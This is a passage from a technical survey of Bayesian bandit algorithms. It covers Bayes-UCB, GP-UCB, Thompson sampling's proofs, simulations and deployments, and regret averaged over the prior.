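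The prior affects only the constants, so a badly chosen prior does not change the leading term as long as it doesn't rule out any possible mean. But the theorem describes extremely long runs. With c = 7 and a million rounds, ln T is 13.8 and c · ln ln T is 18.4, so the lower-order term is larger, and it stays larger until about two billion rounds. The theorem does not apply to the usual choice of c = 0, which explores much less than the theorem assumes, so the case for that choice is empirical.

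kl-UCB+ had a similar history. Garivier and Cappé had noticed that it did better than kl-UCB in simulations, and Kaufmann proved that it reaches the Lai-Robbins bound, but only with the extra factor (ln t)^c and c ≥ 7. *A Note on KL-UCB+ Policy for the Stochastic Bandit* (2019) later supplied a proof for the plain version.

### Gaussian arms and GP-UCB

For a Gaussian posterior, every quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With c = 0 the Bayes-UCB index is

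posterior mean + z(t) · posterior standard deviation,

where z(t) is the quantile of order 1 − 1/t of the standard normal distribution. At t = 101, z is 2.33, and for very large t it approaches √(2 · ln t). The arm in the earlier Gaussian example, with a posterior mean of 1.2 and variance of 0.2 after four rewards, would have an index of 1.2 + 2.33 × 0.447 = 2.24. An arm with the same prior and no trials at all would have an index of 0 + 2.33 × 1 = 2.33, so the learner would try that arm next. With a prior, the learner can also skip arms that look hopeless from the start, which UCB1 cannot do.

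In 2014, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard proposed a variant for Gaussian arms called UCL, for "upper credible limit", in work that modelled how people choose in bandit problems. According to Kaufmann, UCL differs from Bayes-UCB only by using a slightly different quantile level, and its logarithmic regret bound assumes an uninformative prior.

GP-UCB applies the same formula when the arms are correlated, for example when each arm is a setting of an oven's temperature and nearby temperatures give similar results. The learner's prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over whole functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A function called the kernel specifies the covariance between the values at any two points. One observation therefore changes the posterior mean and standard deviation at neighbouring points as well, and the learner can search a continuous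 range without trying every point. In round t, it picks the point x with the largest

μ(x) + √βₜ · σ(x),

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the posterior mean and standard deviation at x, and βₜ grows roughly like ln t.

Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, restates the original regret proof of Srinivas and colleagues, which bounds the loss in each round by the uncertainty at the chosen point. Suppose the unknown function f lies within √βₜ standard deviations of the posterior mean everywhere. Then the best point's value is at most its upper bound, which is at most the upper bound of the chosen point xₜ, which is at most f(xₜ) + 2√βₜ · σ(xₜ). The loss in round t is therefore at most 2√βₜ · σ(xₜ). Over a continuous range, the proof needs a correction that adds at most π²/6 to the total loss.

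It remains to show that the chosen points cannot stay uncertain for long. If the rewards have noise variance s², an observation at xₜ gives ½ · ln(1 + σ(xₜ)²/s²) units of information about f. The total over T rounds cannot exceed γ_T, the most that any T observations could give. Each uncertain choice uses up part of this fixed budget. A short calculation then bounds the regret, with high probability, by a constant times

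√(β_T · T · γ_T).

The quantity γ_T measures how much there is to learn. For K unrelated arms with prior variance 1, it is at most (K/2) · ln(1 + T/(K·s²)), which gives a regret bound of about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For functions of D variables under the very smooth squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows like a power of ln T, and the regret bound is √(T · (ln T)^(D+2)). For the rougher Matérn kernels, which have a smoothness parameter ν, the regret bound is T^((ν + D)/(2ν + D)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. With one variable and ν = 5/2, the exponent is 0.58.

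Iwazaki showed that these bounds are too loose because they assume that the learner gathers as much information as possible, whereas GP-UCB soon concentrates its choices near the maximum. If all T observations were at one point with prior variance 1, the information would be only ½ · ln(1 + T/s²). Iwazaki used this concentration to lower the bound to √T · ln T for the squared exponential kernel in any fixed number of dimensions, and to √T up to logarithmic factors for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, including the example with ν = 5/2. An earlier elimination method due to Scarlett achieved about the same rate, but it requires constants that describe the particular function, such as how far its highest peak stands above the others. Scarlett also proved, for one variable, that no method can do better than order √T. Iwazaki's result holds with high probability but does not bound the average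 regret over the prior, because nobody knows how its constants behave for unusually difficult functions.

With finitely many arms and fixed gaps, GP-UCB's regret grows logarithmically with the number of trials. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) derives this and the corresponding results for UCB1 and its relatives from the single condition that the estimates stay within their stated error with high probability. The continuous problem is harder because some points are always almost as good as the best one, and the closer their values are, the more trials it takes to tell them apart.

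The loss can again grow logarithmically if the goal is to produce a variety of good options instead of the single best. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) studies a learner who should choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The loss then depends on the squared widths of the confidence intervals. For one option, the width after n trials is about 1/√n, so over T trials the widths add up to about 2√T, but their squares add up to only about ln T. This advantage shrinks as the target gets closer to always choosing the best option, and disappears in the limit.

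### Simulations

The 2011 experiments used two problems with success/failure rewards, each run 5,000 times for 500 rounds. The two arms had success rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in one problem and 0.45 and 0.55 in the other. Bayes-UCB had lower regret than kl-UCB in both problems, but the finite-horizon Gittins index had lower regret than either method. UCB and kl-UCB did about equally well when the rates were near one half, where UCB's allowance fits the rewards best, but kl-UCB was clearly better at the low rates.

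Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, added Thompson sampling to the comparison. They ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds for two pairs of arms, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.25 and of 0.8 and 0.9. Thompson sampling always did better than kl-UCB, and it overtook Bayes-UCB in long runs. They also ran a harder test with ten arms, of which one succeeded 10% of the time, three 5%, three 2% and three 1%. For this problem, the Lai-Robbins formula gives a regret of about 173 successes after 20,000 rounds, in which the best arm would yield 2,000 on average. Over 50,000 runs, Thompson sampling did best, but all three methods had average regret close to or below this figure, which is possible because the bound holds only in the limit.

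Kaufmann's later experiments showed a smaller difference between the two Bayesian rules. One set used two arms, with success rates of 0.05 and 0.15 or of 0.75 and 0.8, for 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Another used five arms with exponentially distributed rewards and means of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, for 20,000 rounds and 50,000 runs. Bayes-UCB beat kl-UCB and was sometimes slightly better than Thompson sampling and sometimes slightly worse. The finite-horizon Gittins index, which was practical only for the shorter runs, was clearly the best for success rates of 0.05 and 0.15. All of these problems are small and the learner's model of the rewards is correct, so the rankings may not hold for larger problems or ones where the model is wrong.

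The results were different when Kaufmann averaged regret over the prior. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 success/failure arms and success rates drawn uniformly, every rule's Bayesian regret grew roughly in proportion to ln² T, as Lai's theory predicts. The coefficient of ln² T was close to Lai's optimal constant, (K − 1)/(K + 1), for Thompson sampling and kl-UCB+, and higher for kl-UCB and Bayes-UCB. So although Bayes-UCB can be optimal for each fixed set of means, it apparently isn't optimal on average over its own prior.

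Nearly equal arms probably explain this. With a gap of Δ, the learner tries the worse arm N times, where N is proportional to 1/Δ². When Δ is fixed and T is very large, N is tiny compared with T, so ln(T/N) is almost equal to ln T. But a prior also produces gaps so small that N is a sizeable fraction of T. At those gaps, kl-UCB+ explores less, while Bayes-UCB keeps an allowance close to ln T. In a rough calculation that averages over gaps from 1/√T upwards, an allowance of ln T leads to twice as much regret as one of ln(T · Δ²).

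Thompson sampling is also easier to compute. It needs one draw from each arm's posterior per round, whereas kl-UCB must solve an equation for each arm and Bayes-UCB must compute a quantile. If the quantile has no formula, the learner can estimate it from many posterior draws, which Kaufmann suggests may be more robust than relying on one. But the quantile's level rises each round, and by round 10,000 only one draw in 10,000 lies above it. The learner then needs far more than 10,000 draws to estimate the quantile directly, or must approximate the posterior's tail.

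### Finite-time bounds on Bayesian regret

Lai's results on Bayesian regret applied only in the limit, and for decades the bounds that held for a finite number of rounds grew like √T. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, proved the first logarithmic ones, for a version of Bayes-UCB with Gaussian arms. Let σ² be the reward variance and σ₀² the prior variance of each arm's mean. For a run of T rounds, the index is

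posterior mean + √(2 · ln T) · posterior standard deviation.

For T = 1,000, the multiplier is 3.72 throughout the run, somewhat above the 3.09 for the exact 1 − 1/T quantile.

The proof begins with fixed means, like the one for UCB1. While every mean lies within its allowance, the learner takes an arm only if its gap Δ is at most twice that arm's allowance, which gives

Δ ≤ 2 · √(2 · ln T / (1/σ₀² + N/σ²)).

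Solving for the number of trials N gives

N ≤ 8σ² · ln T / Δ² − σ²/σ₀².

The last term accounts for the prior, which has the same effect as having already tried every arm σ²/σ₀² times. With σ = 1, the prior is equivalent to four trials of each arm if σ₀ = 0.5, and to a hundred if σ₀ = 0.1. For a gap of 1 and a run of 1,000 rounds, the four trials reduce the limit from 55 to 51.

Multiplying this by Δ and averaging over the prior gives a bound on Bayesian regret. The proof treats gaps below 1/T as if they were 1/T, which adds at most one unit of regret over the whole run. As in Lai's analysis, nearly equal arms contribute a second logarithm, and the resulting bound matches Lai's lower bound up to a constant factor. That factor is not tight, because the 8 in the limit on N is four times the constant in the Lai-Robbins bound for Gaussian rewards.

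The new bound also reflects how hard the typical problem is. For two arms, its leading term contains the factor

(1/σ₀) · exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4σ₀²)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the prior means. This measures how likely the arms are to be nearly equal. It is small if the prior means are far apart compared with σ₀, and also if σ₀ is very large, since the gap is then probably large too. A vaguer prior can therefore mean less regret. The older √T bounds use the prior variance but not the prior means, so they cannot show when a problem is easy. But if small gaps are common, a √T bound can be the lower of the two, and the smaller one always applies.

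Atsidakou and colleagues compared the bounds with simulated regret on ten Gaussian arms over 1,000 rounds, averaged over 10,000 runs. One arm had a prior mean of 1 and the others 0, with σ₀ = 1. Bayes-UCB had lower regret than UCB1, and its advantage grew as the prior became more informative. The logarithmic bound was much closer to the simulated regret than the √T bound was. If σ is also 1, the √T formula gives about 1,345, or more than 1.3 per round, which is of little use when the arms' means typically differ by about that much. Bayes-UCB also had lower regret than UCB1 in tests with other numbers of arms and with non-Gaussian rewards.

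The analysis also covers UCB1, whose bound lacks the term for the value of the prior. As σ₀ shrinks, Bayes-UCB's regret stays below a constant, while UCB1's bound remains logarithmic. Over very long runs this difference becomes negligible relative to total regret, so it does not appear in Lai's asymptotic theory.

Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits*, find exact values of Bayesian regret in a more specialised model, where the learner meets a fresh set of arms in each round. Each arm has a random list of features, and its reward depends on them through unknown weights that are the same in every round. When there are very many features and the number of rounds is proportional to that number, every strategy learns about the weights at the same rate, to a first approximation. Exploring then gains nothing,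 and the greedy rule, which takes the arm with the highest posterior mean, has the lowest possible Bayesian regret to leading order. Thompson sampling's regret is up to twice as large. The paper does not analyse upper-quantile rules separately, but its lower bound holds for every strategy, so they cannot beat the greedy rule to leading order. Unlike the bandits earlier in this section, this model has no neglected arm whose value stays unknown until the learner tries it.

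## From 2010: Thompson sampling returns, first in experiments and then in proofs

Thompson's 1933 rule received little attention in the bandit literature until about 2010, when engineers and statisticians began to report good results with it. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) reports that Microsoft's adPredictor, which estimated click rates for search advertisements on Bing, used the idea. The proofs available at the time showed only that the average loss per round goes to zero in the long run, which Robbins's forced trials had already achieved in 1952.

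### The algorithm, and draws as random quantiles

For success/failure arms with uniform priors, the learner keeps a count of successes Sᵢ and failures Fᵢ for each arm. Every round has three steps:

1. Draw θᵢ from Beta(Sᵢ + 1, Fᵢ + 1), independently for each arm.
2. Take the arm with the largest θᵢ.
3. Add 1 to that arm's Sᵢ after a success, or to its Fᵢ after a failure.

Agrawal and Goyal extended this to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, after a reward of 0.7, the learner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and records heads as a success. The chance of recording a success equals the arm's mean, so guarantees for success/failure arms still apply. The coin adds noise, so an arm that always gives a reward of 0.7 looks as variable as one that gives 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise.

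A computer can draw θᵢ by picking a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the quantile of order U of arm i's posterior. Thompson sampling, like Bayes-UCB, then scores each arm by a posterior quantile. In round t, Bayes-UCB uses the quantile of order 1 − 1/t for every arm, while Thompson sampling picks a new U for each arm. A draw therefore exceeds the arm's Bayes-UCB index with probability 1/t and falls below the posterior median with probability 1/2.

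With arms A and B from the earlier table, Bayes-UCB always takes B next. To find how often Thompson sampling does, note that B's posterior, Beta(2,1), puts probability x² below any value x. If A's draw is X_A, B's draw is larger with probability 1 − X_A². Averaging over A's posterior, Beta(91,11), gives

P(choose B) = 1 − E[X_A²] = 1 − (91 × 92)/(102 × 103) = 0.203,

or 20.3%, as Thompson's exact formula gave. Arm A's posterior is so narrow that its draw is nearly always close to 0.89. Arm B's draw is √U, which exceeds 0.89 only if U is above about 0.8.

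If B then fails, its posterior becomes Beta(2,2) and its chance of being chosen next drops to 3.5%, whereas a success raises that chance to 28.7%. At 3.5% per round, the average wait for B's next trial is about thirty rounds, as under Bayes-UCB, but the trial could come at once or after a hundred rounds.

### The experiments that revived interest

Chapelle and Li published the most influential tests in 2011, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. Both worked at Yahoo, where choosing advertisements and news stories was a very large bandit problem.

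They first simulated problems in which the best arm succeeded half the time and the other 9 or 99 arms had success rates lower by 0.1 or by 0.02, and they averaged each result over 100 runs. Thompson sampling had lower regret than a UCB rule with a tighter allowance than UCB1's. Its regret grew at close to the Lai-Robbins rate, which is about 45 · ln T for ten arms and a gap of 0.1. Only the slopes can be compared, because Chapelle and Li shifted the theoretical line vertically to fit it on their graphs. Thompson sampling also did better than UCB when the success rates were 0.1 and 0.08, far from the uniform prior's mean of one half.

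Chapelle and Li tested two modifications to see whether random draws explore more than necessary. A low draw seems pointless because it can only discourage the learner from trying an uncertain arm, so the "optimistic" version replaces any draw below the posterior mean with the mean. With ten arms and a gap of 0.02, this reduced regret only slightly. Chapelle and Li suggest that when there are many arms, the winning draw is usually above its arm's mean anyway.

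The other modification divided both parameters of each Beta posterior by a constant α. Setting α = 0.25 narrows each arm's posterior as much as having four times the data would. With α below 1, average regret was often lower, except in very long runs, but some individual runs had very large regret. Narrower posteriors make the learner explore less, so it wastes fewer trials if its early estimates are right but takes longer to correct wrong ones.

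The advertising experiment used real page visits and real advertisements but simulated clicks. About 13,000 visits arrived each hour for four days, and for each one the learner chose among an average of 1,364 eligible advertisements. There were too many to learn about each one separately, so the learner predicted clicks with logistic regression, a model in which each feature of the user, page or advertisement multiplies the odds of a click by some factor. In Thompson sampling, the learner drew one set of feature weights from the posterior and chose the advertisement with the highest predicted click rate under those weights.

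| Method | Best setting tested | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | standard deviations halved | 3.72% |
| Thompson sampling | unmodified | 3.81% |
| LinUCB, a UCB rule for arms with features | α = 2 | 4.14% |
| Greedy, with 1% random choices | – | 4.98% |
| Greedy | – | 5.00% |
| Random choice | – | 31.95% |

Greedy choice did surprisingly well here, probably because differences among visits caused some accidental exploration. Purely random choices did so badly that mixing in a few of them gained almost nothing. However, Chapelle and Li generated the clicks from a logistic model, the same form the learner assumed, so the experiment did not test what happens when that form is wrong.

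### When many choices come before any feedback

A website rarely updates its model after every click. Results arrive in batches, so the learner makes thousands of choices on the same information. To measure the effect of this delay, Chapelle and Li simulated a million rounds with ten items, replacing one item about every thousand rounds. They varied the number of rounds between batches of feedback and averaged regret over 100 runs.

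| Rounds between updates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB regret | 24,145 | 25,662 | 37,141 | 226,220 |
| Thompson sampling regret | 9,105 | 9,049 | 11,550 | 59,256 |
| Ratio | 2.65 | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.82 |

Thompson sampling had most of its advantage even without delay. But the ratio of UCB's regret to Thompson sampling's rose steadily as the delay grew. Updating every thousand rounds instead of immediately multiplied UCB's regret by 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by 6.5.

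Arms A and B show why randomness helps. Suppose the next hundred choices come before any feedback. UCB1 and Bayes-UCB would choose B every time, because nothing would lower its index. Thompson sampling would choose B about twenty times and A about eighty. If the true success rates are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the deterministic rules lose 40 successes on average and Thompson sampling loses about 8, and twenty trials are plenty to show that B is worse. If B's rate is 0.95 instead, the deterministic rules lose nothing and Thompson sampling loses about 4. A designer could make an upper-bound rule spread its choices too, for instance by counting trials with pending results when computing the allowance, but Thompson sampling does so without modification.

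The news experiment tested delays on real clicks. For a random fraction of visits during one week of June 2009, Yahoo's front page showed an article picked uniformly at random from a current pool of about 20. This produced more than 34 million records of a user, an article and whether the user clicked. Chapelle and Li compared learning algorithms on these records, updating each algorithm every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with short delays but got significantly fewer clicks as the delay grew. With one-hour delays, Thompson sampling and its optimistic version did significantly better than the other methods.

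The theoretical counterpart came a decade later. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, proved a regret bound for the unmodified algorithm when each result arrives after a random delay. Let dᵢ(q) be the number of rounds within which a share q of arm i's results arrive. For two success/failure arms with fixed means, regret is at most of order

(1/q₁ + 1/q₂) · ln T + d₁(q₁) + d₂(q₂)

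for any choice of q₁ and q₂, with constants that depend on the gap. If half of the results arrive within 50 rounds, one can set both shares to ½. The bound then stays finite even if the other half take for ever, and hence even if the average delay is infinite. In simulations with six kinds of delay, Thompson sampling matched or beat several UCB and elimination methods, including some designed for the type of delay in question.

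The proof assumes that delays are independent of rewards. This would fail if, for example, a site learned of clicks at once but waited an hour before recording that a user had not clicked. In Wu and Wager's bound, the extra regret from delay grows in proportion to the number of arms, whereas in the bound for a competing elimination method it grows only logarithmically. They left open whether Thompson sampling's regret really grows this fast or the proof is too loose, though Thompson sampling did well in their tests with 20 arms.

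### Why recorded probabilities are useful later

Logs of random choices can also help evaluate methods that nobody has run yet. Yahoo's site had chosen each article in the records at random, with equal probability. To test a new algorithm, Chapelle and Li gave it one visit at a time and compared its choice with the article the user saw. If the two matched, the algorithm received the recorded result; otherwise, the record was discarded. Because the original choices were random, the remaining records are a fair sample of what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the articles. With 20 articles, about one record in 20 remains, or roughly 1.7 million of the 34 million. With over a thousand eligible advertisements, far too few would remain, so the advertising experiment used simulated clicks.

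Thompson sampling's choices are not equally likely, but an analyst can correct for that if the log records their probabilities. Suppose the learner chose B in one round with probability 0.203, and the analyst wants to know how well a policy of always choosing B would have done. The analyst divides each reward from B by the probability of choosing B in that round, which in this example means multiplying by about 4.9, and counts rounds in which the learner chose A as zero. The average over all rounds is an unbiased estimate of B's success rate. In the example round, Bayes-UCB would have chosen B with certainty, so that round could contribute nothing to an estimate for A.

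Small probabilities limit this method. If the learner had only a 0.1% chance of choosing an arm, one success counts a thousand times, and the estimate can be far off in any single dataset. Chapelle and Li note that such reweighting works for a fixed policy but not for an algorithm that keeps learning from its own results. An analyst also can't simply apply textbook confidence intervals to each arm's average, because earlier rewards influenced how many trials the arm received. *Thompson sampling: Precise arm-pull dynamics and adaptive inference* (2026) studies when standard inference can still be made to work. If one of two arms is worse, the number of trials of each settles near a predictable value in the long run, which helps, but in general the counts behave in more complicated ways.

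### Deployments

The gaming platform Roblox uses Thompson sampling to choose a game's thumbnail image. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in unusual detail. Data reach the algorithm three to seven hours late, so during that time only the prior determines how often users see a new thumbnail.

With a uniform prior, if the best existing thumbnail has a well-established success rate of 9%, a new one's draw beats it with probability 0.91. Zhao and colleagues simulated this case with five existing arms, whose success rates ran from 5% to 9%, and a deliberately poor new arm at 1%. The learner updated after every 10,000 choices. The uniform prior produced about 8,034 successes in total, compared with 8,798 for the best version of their own prior. Putting 91% of one batch's choices on the bad arm would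 lose about 730 successes, nearly all of the difference.

Their remedy is to choose the prior so that the new arm's draw beats the current leader's with a set probability ε. This is the same quantity as the 20.3% for arms A and B, but here the designers fix it and solve for the prior. On Roblox they gave the prior a tenth of the weight of the leader's data from the previous week, or about 17 hours of observations.

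A 20-day experiment randomly assigned whole games to the existing system, ε = 3% or ε = 10%. The main measure was the share of thumbnail views that led to a play session above a set length. Compared with the existing system, it rose by 0.20% with ε = 3% and by 0.19% with ε = 10%. The share of views that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% and 50.6%, respectively. Roblox adopted the 10% version, partly because game developers could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought the system was neglecting their new images.

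The experiment is weaker evidence for the new prior than these figures suggest, because the new system also kept the old data. The existing system discarded all data on the old thumbnails whenever a new one arrived and restarted every arm from the uniform prior. No group received only one of the two changes, so keeping the data may explain much of the improvement.

Thompson sampling has also returned to health care. Oralytics, a phone app linked to an electric toothbrush, decides twice a day whether to send its user a message encouraging better brushing. Its algorithm generalises Thompson sampling to decisions that depend on the user's circumstances. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes plans for about 70 users over ten weeks, or 140 decisions per user. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*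 (2024) describes the registered clinical trial that followed. After the trial, researchers resampled its data to reconsider their design choices and study how the algorithm had behaved.

Thompson sampling can lower regret during a campaign without improving the final choice. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulated tests of 10 marketing messages written by people and 10 or 30 refined by AI, using open rates from a real campaign. Each test had only three batches, with the first divided evenly among the messages. Over 1,000 simulated runs, Thompson sampling identified the best message about as well as splitting every batch evenly. Its benefit was in the rewards collected during the test. With 30 AI messages and 100,000 views, regret was 66% lower than if the sender had always used the best human message.

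### The hard part of the proof: an unlucky best arm

None of these results guaranteed that Thompson sampling would eventually recover from a bad start. The standard proof for upper-bound rules relies on the best arm's index rarely falling below that arm's true mean, but a posterior draw for the best arm falls below the true mean about half the time, even after a million trials of that arm.

Agrawal and Goyal took another approach, which is easiest to follow with two arms. After 24 · ln T / Δ² trials of the worse arm, its posterior is so narrow that its draws almost always stay close to its true mean μ₂. These trials add at most 24 · ln T / Δ to the regret. From then on, the learner takes the better arm whenever that arm's draw exceeds roughly μ₂. It remains to bound how long the learner can go without taking the better arm.

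While the learner ignores the best arm, that arm's posterior doesn't change, so each round gives it the same probability p of a high enough draw. The learner therefore takes the worse arm 1/p − 1 times on average before returning to the best one. Suppose the success rates are 0.9 and 0.8 and the best arm fails on its first trial. Its posterior is then Beta(1,2), which exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the average wait is 24 rounds. With no successes, the average wait is 124 rounds after two failures and 15,624 after five.

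The expected wait is finite, even though each further failure makes the wait about five times longer. The best arm fails its first j trials with probability 0.1^j, and the wait is then about 5^(j+1) rounds, so a run of j failures adds about 5 × 0.5^j rounds to the expected wait, and the sum of these terms over all j is finite. The same holds for any two success rates, because the best arm is always less likely than the worse one to begin with j failures. A greedy learner in the same position may never return to the best arm.

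The wait varies considerably around the average. If the best arm's first trial succeeds, which happens 90% of the time, the next wait averages only 1.8 rounds. The 10% of cases in which it fails account for 60% of the expected wait after that trial.

The full proof covers every mixture of successes and failures, not only unbroken runs, and it gives a regret for two arms of order

ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³.

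This was the first logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling. More arms complicate the argument, because the best arm's draw may beat those of all the arms with many trials and still lose to the draw of an arm with few. Agrawal and Goyal assumed the worst possible timing for these losses and obtained a bound of order (Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²)² · ln T. For ten arms with nine gaps of 0.1, the factor in front of ln T is 810,000 before any constants, compared with 720 in UCB1's guarantee. The bound had the right growth in T but was too large to be a useful estimate.

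### Reaching the Lai-Robbins rate

Kaufmann and colleagues closed this gap in 2012 with a proof that uses Bayes-UCB directly. Let arm 1 be the best, and let N₁ be its number of trials so far. They compare its draw not with its mean μ₁ but with the lower value

μ₁ − √(6 · ln t / N₁).

If arm 1's draw is above this value and the learner still takes inferior arm i, then arm i's draw must be above it too. Either that draw exceeds arm i's Bayes-UCB index, or the index is also above this value. With the index at level 1 − 1/(t · ln T), a draw exceeds it at most twice on average in the whole run. The analysis of kl-UCB already bounds the number of rounds with a high index at about ln T / d(μᵢ, μ₁).

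This works only if arm 1, the best arm, has had enough trials for the margin √(6 · ln t / N₁) to be small. The hardest part of the proof shows that arm 1 almost always gets at least t^b trials by round t, for some power b between 0 and 1 that depends on the means. If it had fewer, it would have to go unchosen for about t^(1−b) consecutive rounds at some point, which is about a hundred rounds when t = 10,000 and b = ½. During that stretch, the other arms' posteriors would become narrow, while arm 1 would have a new chance in every round to produce the winning draw. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that the probabilities of arm 1 having fewer than t^b trials, added over all rounds t, have a finite sum.

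The result is that for every ε > 0,

R(T; μ) ≤ (1 + ε) · Σᵢ Δᵢ · (ln T + ln ln T) / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) + C,

where C depends on ε and the means but not on T. Thompson sampling with uniform priors thus matches the Lai-Robbins bound for success/failure arms, 79 years after Thompson proposed it. *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* (2013) extended the result to other reward distributions with one unknown parameter, using the Jeffreys prior, a default prior that does not depend on how one chooses to express that parameter.

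Later in 2012, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, gave a shorter proof of the Lai-Robbins rate. They pick a threshold between μᵢ and μ₁ and let p be the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds it. Provided that arm i's average and draw are not unusually high,

P(take arm i) ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · P(take the best arm).

To see why, suppose that arm i has the highest draw among the inferior arms and that this draw is below the threshold. The best arm is then chosen with probability at least p, and arm i with probability at most 1 − p, so arm i is at most (1 − p)/p times as likely to be chosen as the best arm. For p = 0.04 this factor is 24, the same as the average wait after one failure. As the best arm collects trials, p approaches 1 so fast that the expected total of these factors stays finite. This argument handles many arms at once and avoids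 the huge constants of the first proof.

It also yields a bound that does not depend on the gaps:

R(T; μ) ≤ C · √(K · T · ln T),

where C is the same for every problem. A logarithmic bound becomes very large when the gaps are tiny, although choosing a nearly optimal arm costs little. Over T rounds, a gap of Δ can cost at most T · Δ, while learning to avoid all the inferior arms costs about K · ln T / Δ. The two are equal when Δ is √(K · ln T / T), and both are then √(K · T · ln T). UCB1 has a guarantee of the same order.

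The proofs show that random draws explore enough, but not why this particular amount of randomness should be a good compromise. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that regret analysis does not explain what trade-off between exploration and reward the rule is optimising.

### Variants that change the draws

No strategy can guarantee regret below order √(K · T) on every problem, and a method whose worst-case regret grows at this rate is minimax optimal. Thompson sampling's bound exceeded this rate by a factor of √(ln T). According to *MOTS* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020), Agrawal and Goyal later reduced the factor to √(ln K) for Gaussian priors and proved that it cannot be removed in that case. The standard Gaussian algorithm is therefore not minimax optimal, though the factor is only about 1.5 for ten arms and 2.6 for a thousand.

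MOTS removes it by cutting off very high draws. The learner draws from a normal distribution centred on arm i's sample mean μ̂ᵢ, with a variance slightly larger than 1/Nᵢ, and replaces any draw above

μ̂ᵢ + √((α/Nᵢ) · max{0, ln(T/(K · Nᵢ))})

with this limit, where α is at least 4. For ten arms, 10,000 rounds and α = 4, the limit for an arm with 100 trials is 0.30 above its average, or about three standard deviations, so it seldom matters. For an arm with 1,000 trials, the limit is the average itself, and no draw can make the arm look better than its record. Well-tested arms then cannot keep winning through lucky draws.

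Jin and colleagues proved that this reduces worst-case regret to order √(K · T). In their experiments, MOTS also beat UCB and Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors. But the learner must know the number of rounds in advance, and the wider normal distribution makes long-run regret exceed the Lai-Robbins rate by a constant factor. A version that draws from a distribution with a heavier tail than the normal achieves both the √(K · T) order and the Lai-Robbins rate when rewards are Gaussian.

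Part of the original algorithm's remaining disadvantage turned out to be a weakness in the proofs. *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) showed that standard Thompson sampling has regret of order √(K · T · ln K) for success/failure arms as well as Gaussian ones, while still reaching the Lai-Robbins rate. The paper also introduced ExpTS+, a variant that sometimes uses an arm's sample mean in place of a random draw. This removes the √(ln K) factor and makes the variant optimal by both measures for a broad family of reward distributions. However, ExpTS+ loses a UCB-like guarantee on regret over a limited number of rounds at fixed gaps, which holds for the version that always uses random draws.

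Clipping also works when the learner can update only occasionally. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) gives a batched version of MOTS that keeps the √(K · T) rate with on the order of K · ln T updates. For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 138 updates, up to a constant factor, instead of a million.

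## From 2013: regret averaged over the prior

The proofs in the previous section hold the true means fixed and assume particular priors and unrelated arms. Averaging regret over the learner's own prior gives a much shorter proof that works for any prior, including those under which one arm's rewards carry information about another's.

### Borrowing an upper bound

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, start from a property of Thompson sampling. Let J be the arm the learner chooses in some round, and J⋆ the best arm. Given the history, J is random because the learner draws it, and J⋆ is random because the learner doesn't know the means. The two have the same distribution because Thompson sampling chooses each arm with its posterior probability of being best.

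Now give every arm i a number U(i) that depends only on the history, such as its UCB1 or Bayes-UCB index. Since J and J⋆ have the same distribution, U(J) and U(J⋆) have the same average. The expected loss in the round is therefore

E[μ(J⋆) − μ(J)]

= E[μ(J⋆) − μ(J) + U(J) − U(J⋆)]

= E[μ(J⋆) − U(J⋆)] + E[U(J) − μ(J)].

The second line adds U(J) and subtracts U(J⋆), which leaves the average unchanged, and the third regroups the terms. The first term is how far U falls short of the best arm's mean, and the second is how far U exceeds the chosen arm's mean. Summing over all T rounds gives the Bayesian regret.

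Arms A and B from the earlier table illustrate the split. Their Bayes-UCB indices are 0.952 and 0.995, and they are best with probabilities 0.797 and 0.203, so U averages 0.961 for both J and J⋆. The expected mean is 0.904 for the best arm and 0.846 for the chosen arm. The two terms are therefore 0.904 − 0.961 = −0.057 and 0.961 − 0.846 = 0.115, which add up to the expected loss of 0.058. Any other U would give the same total, so a proof can use one that makes both terms easy to bound.

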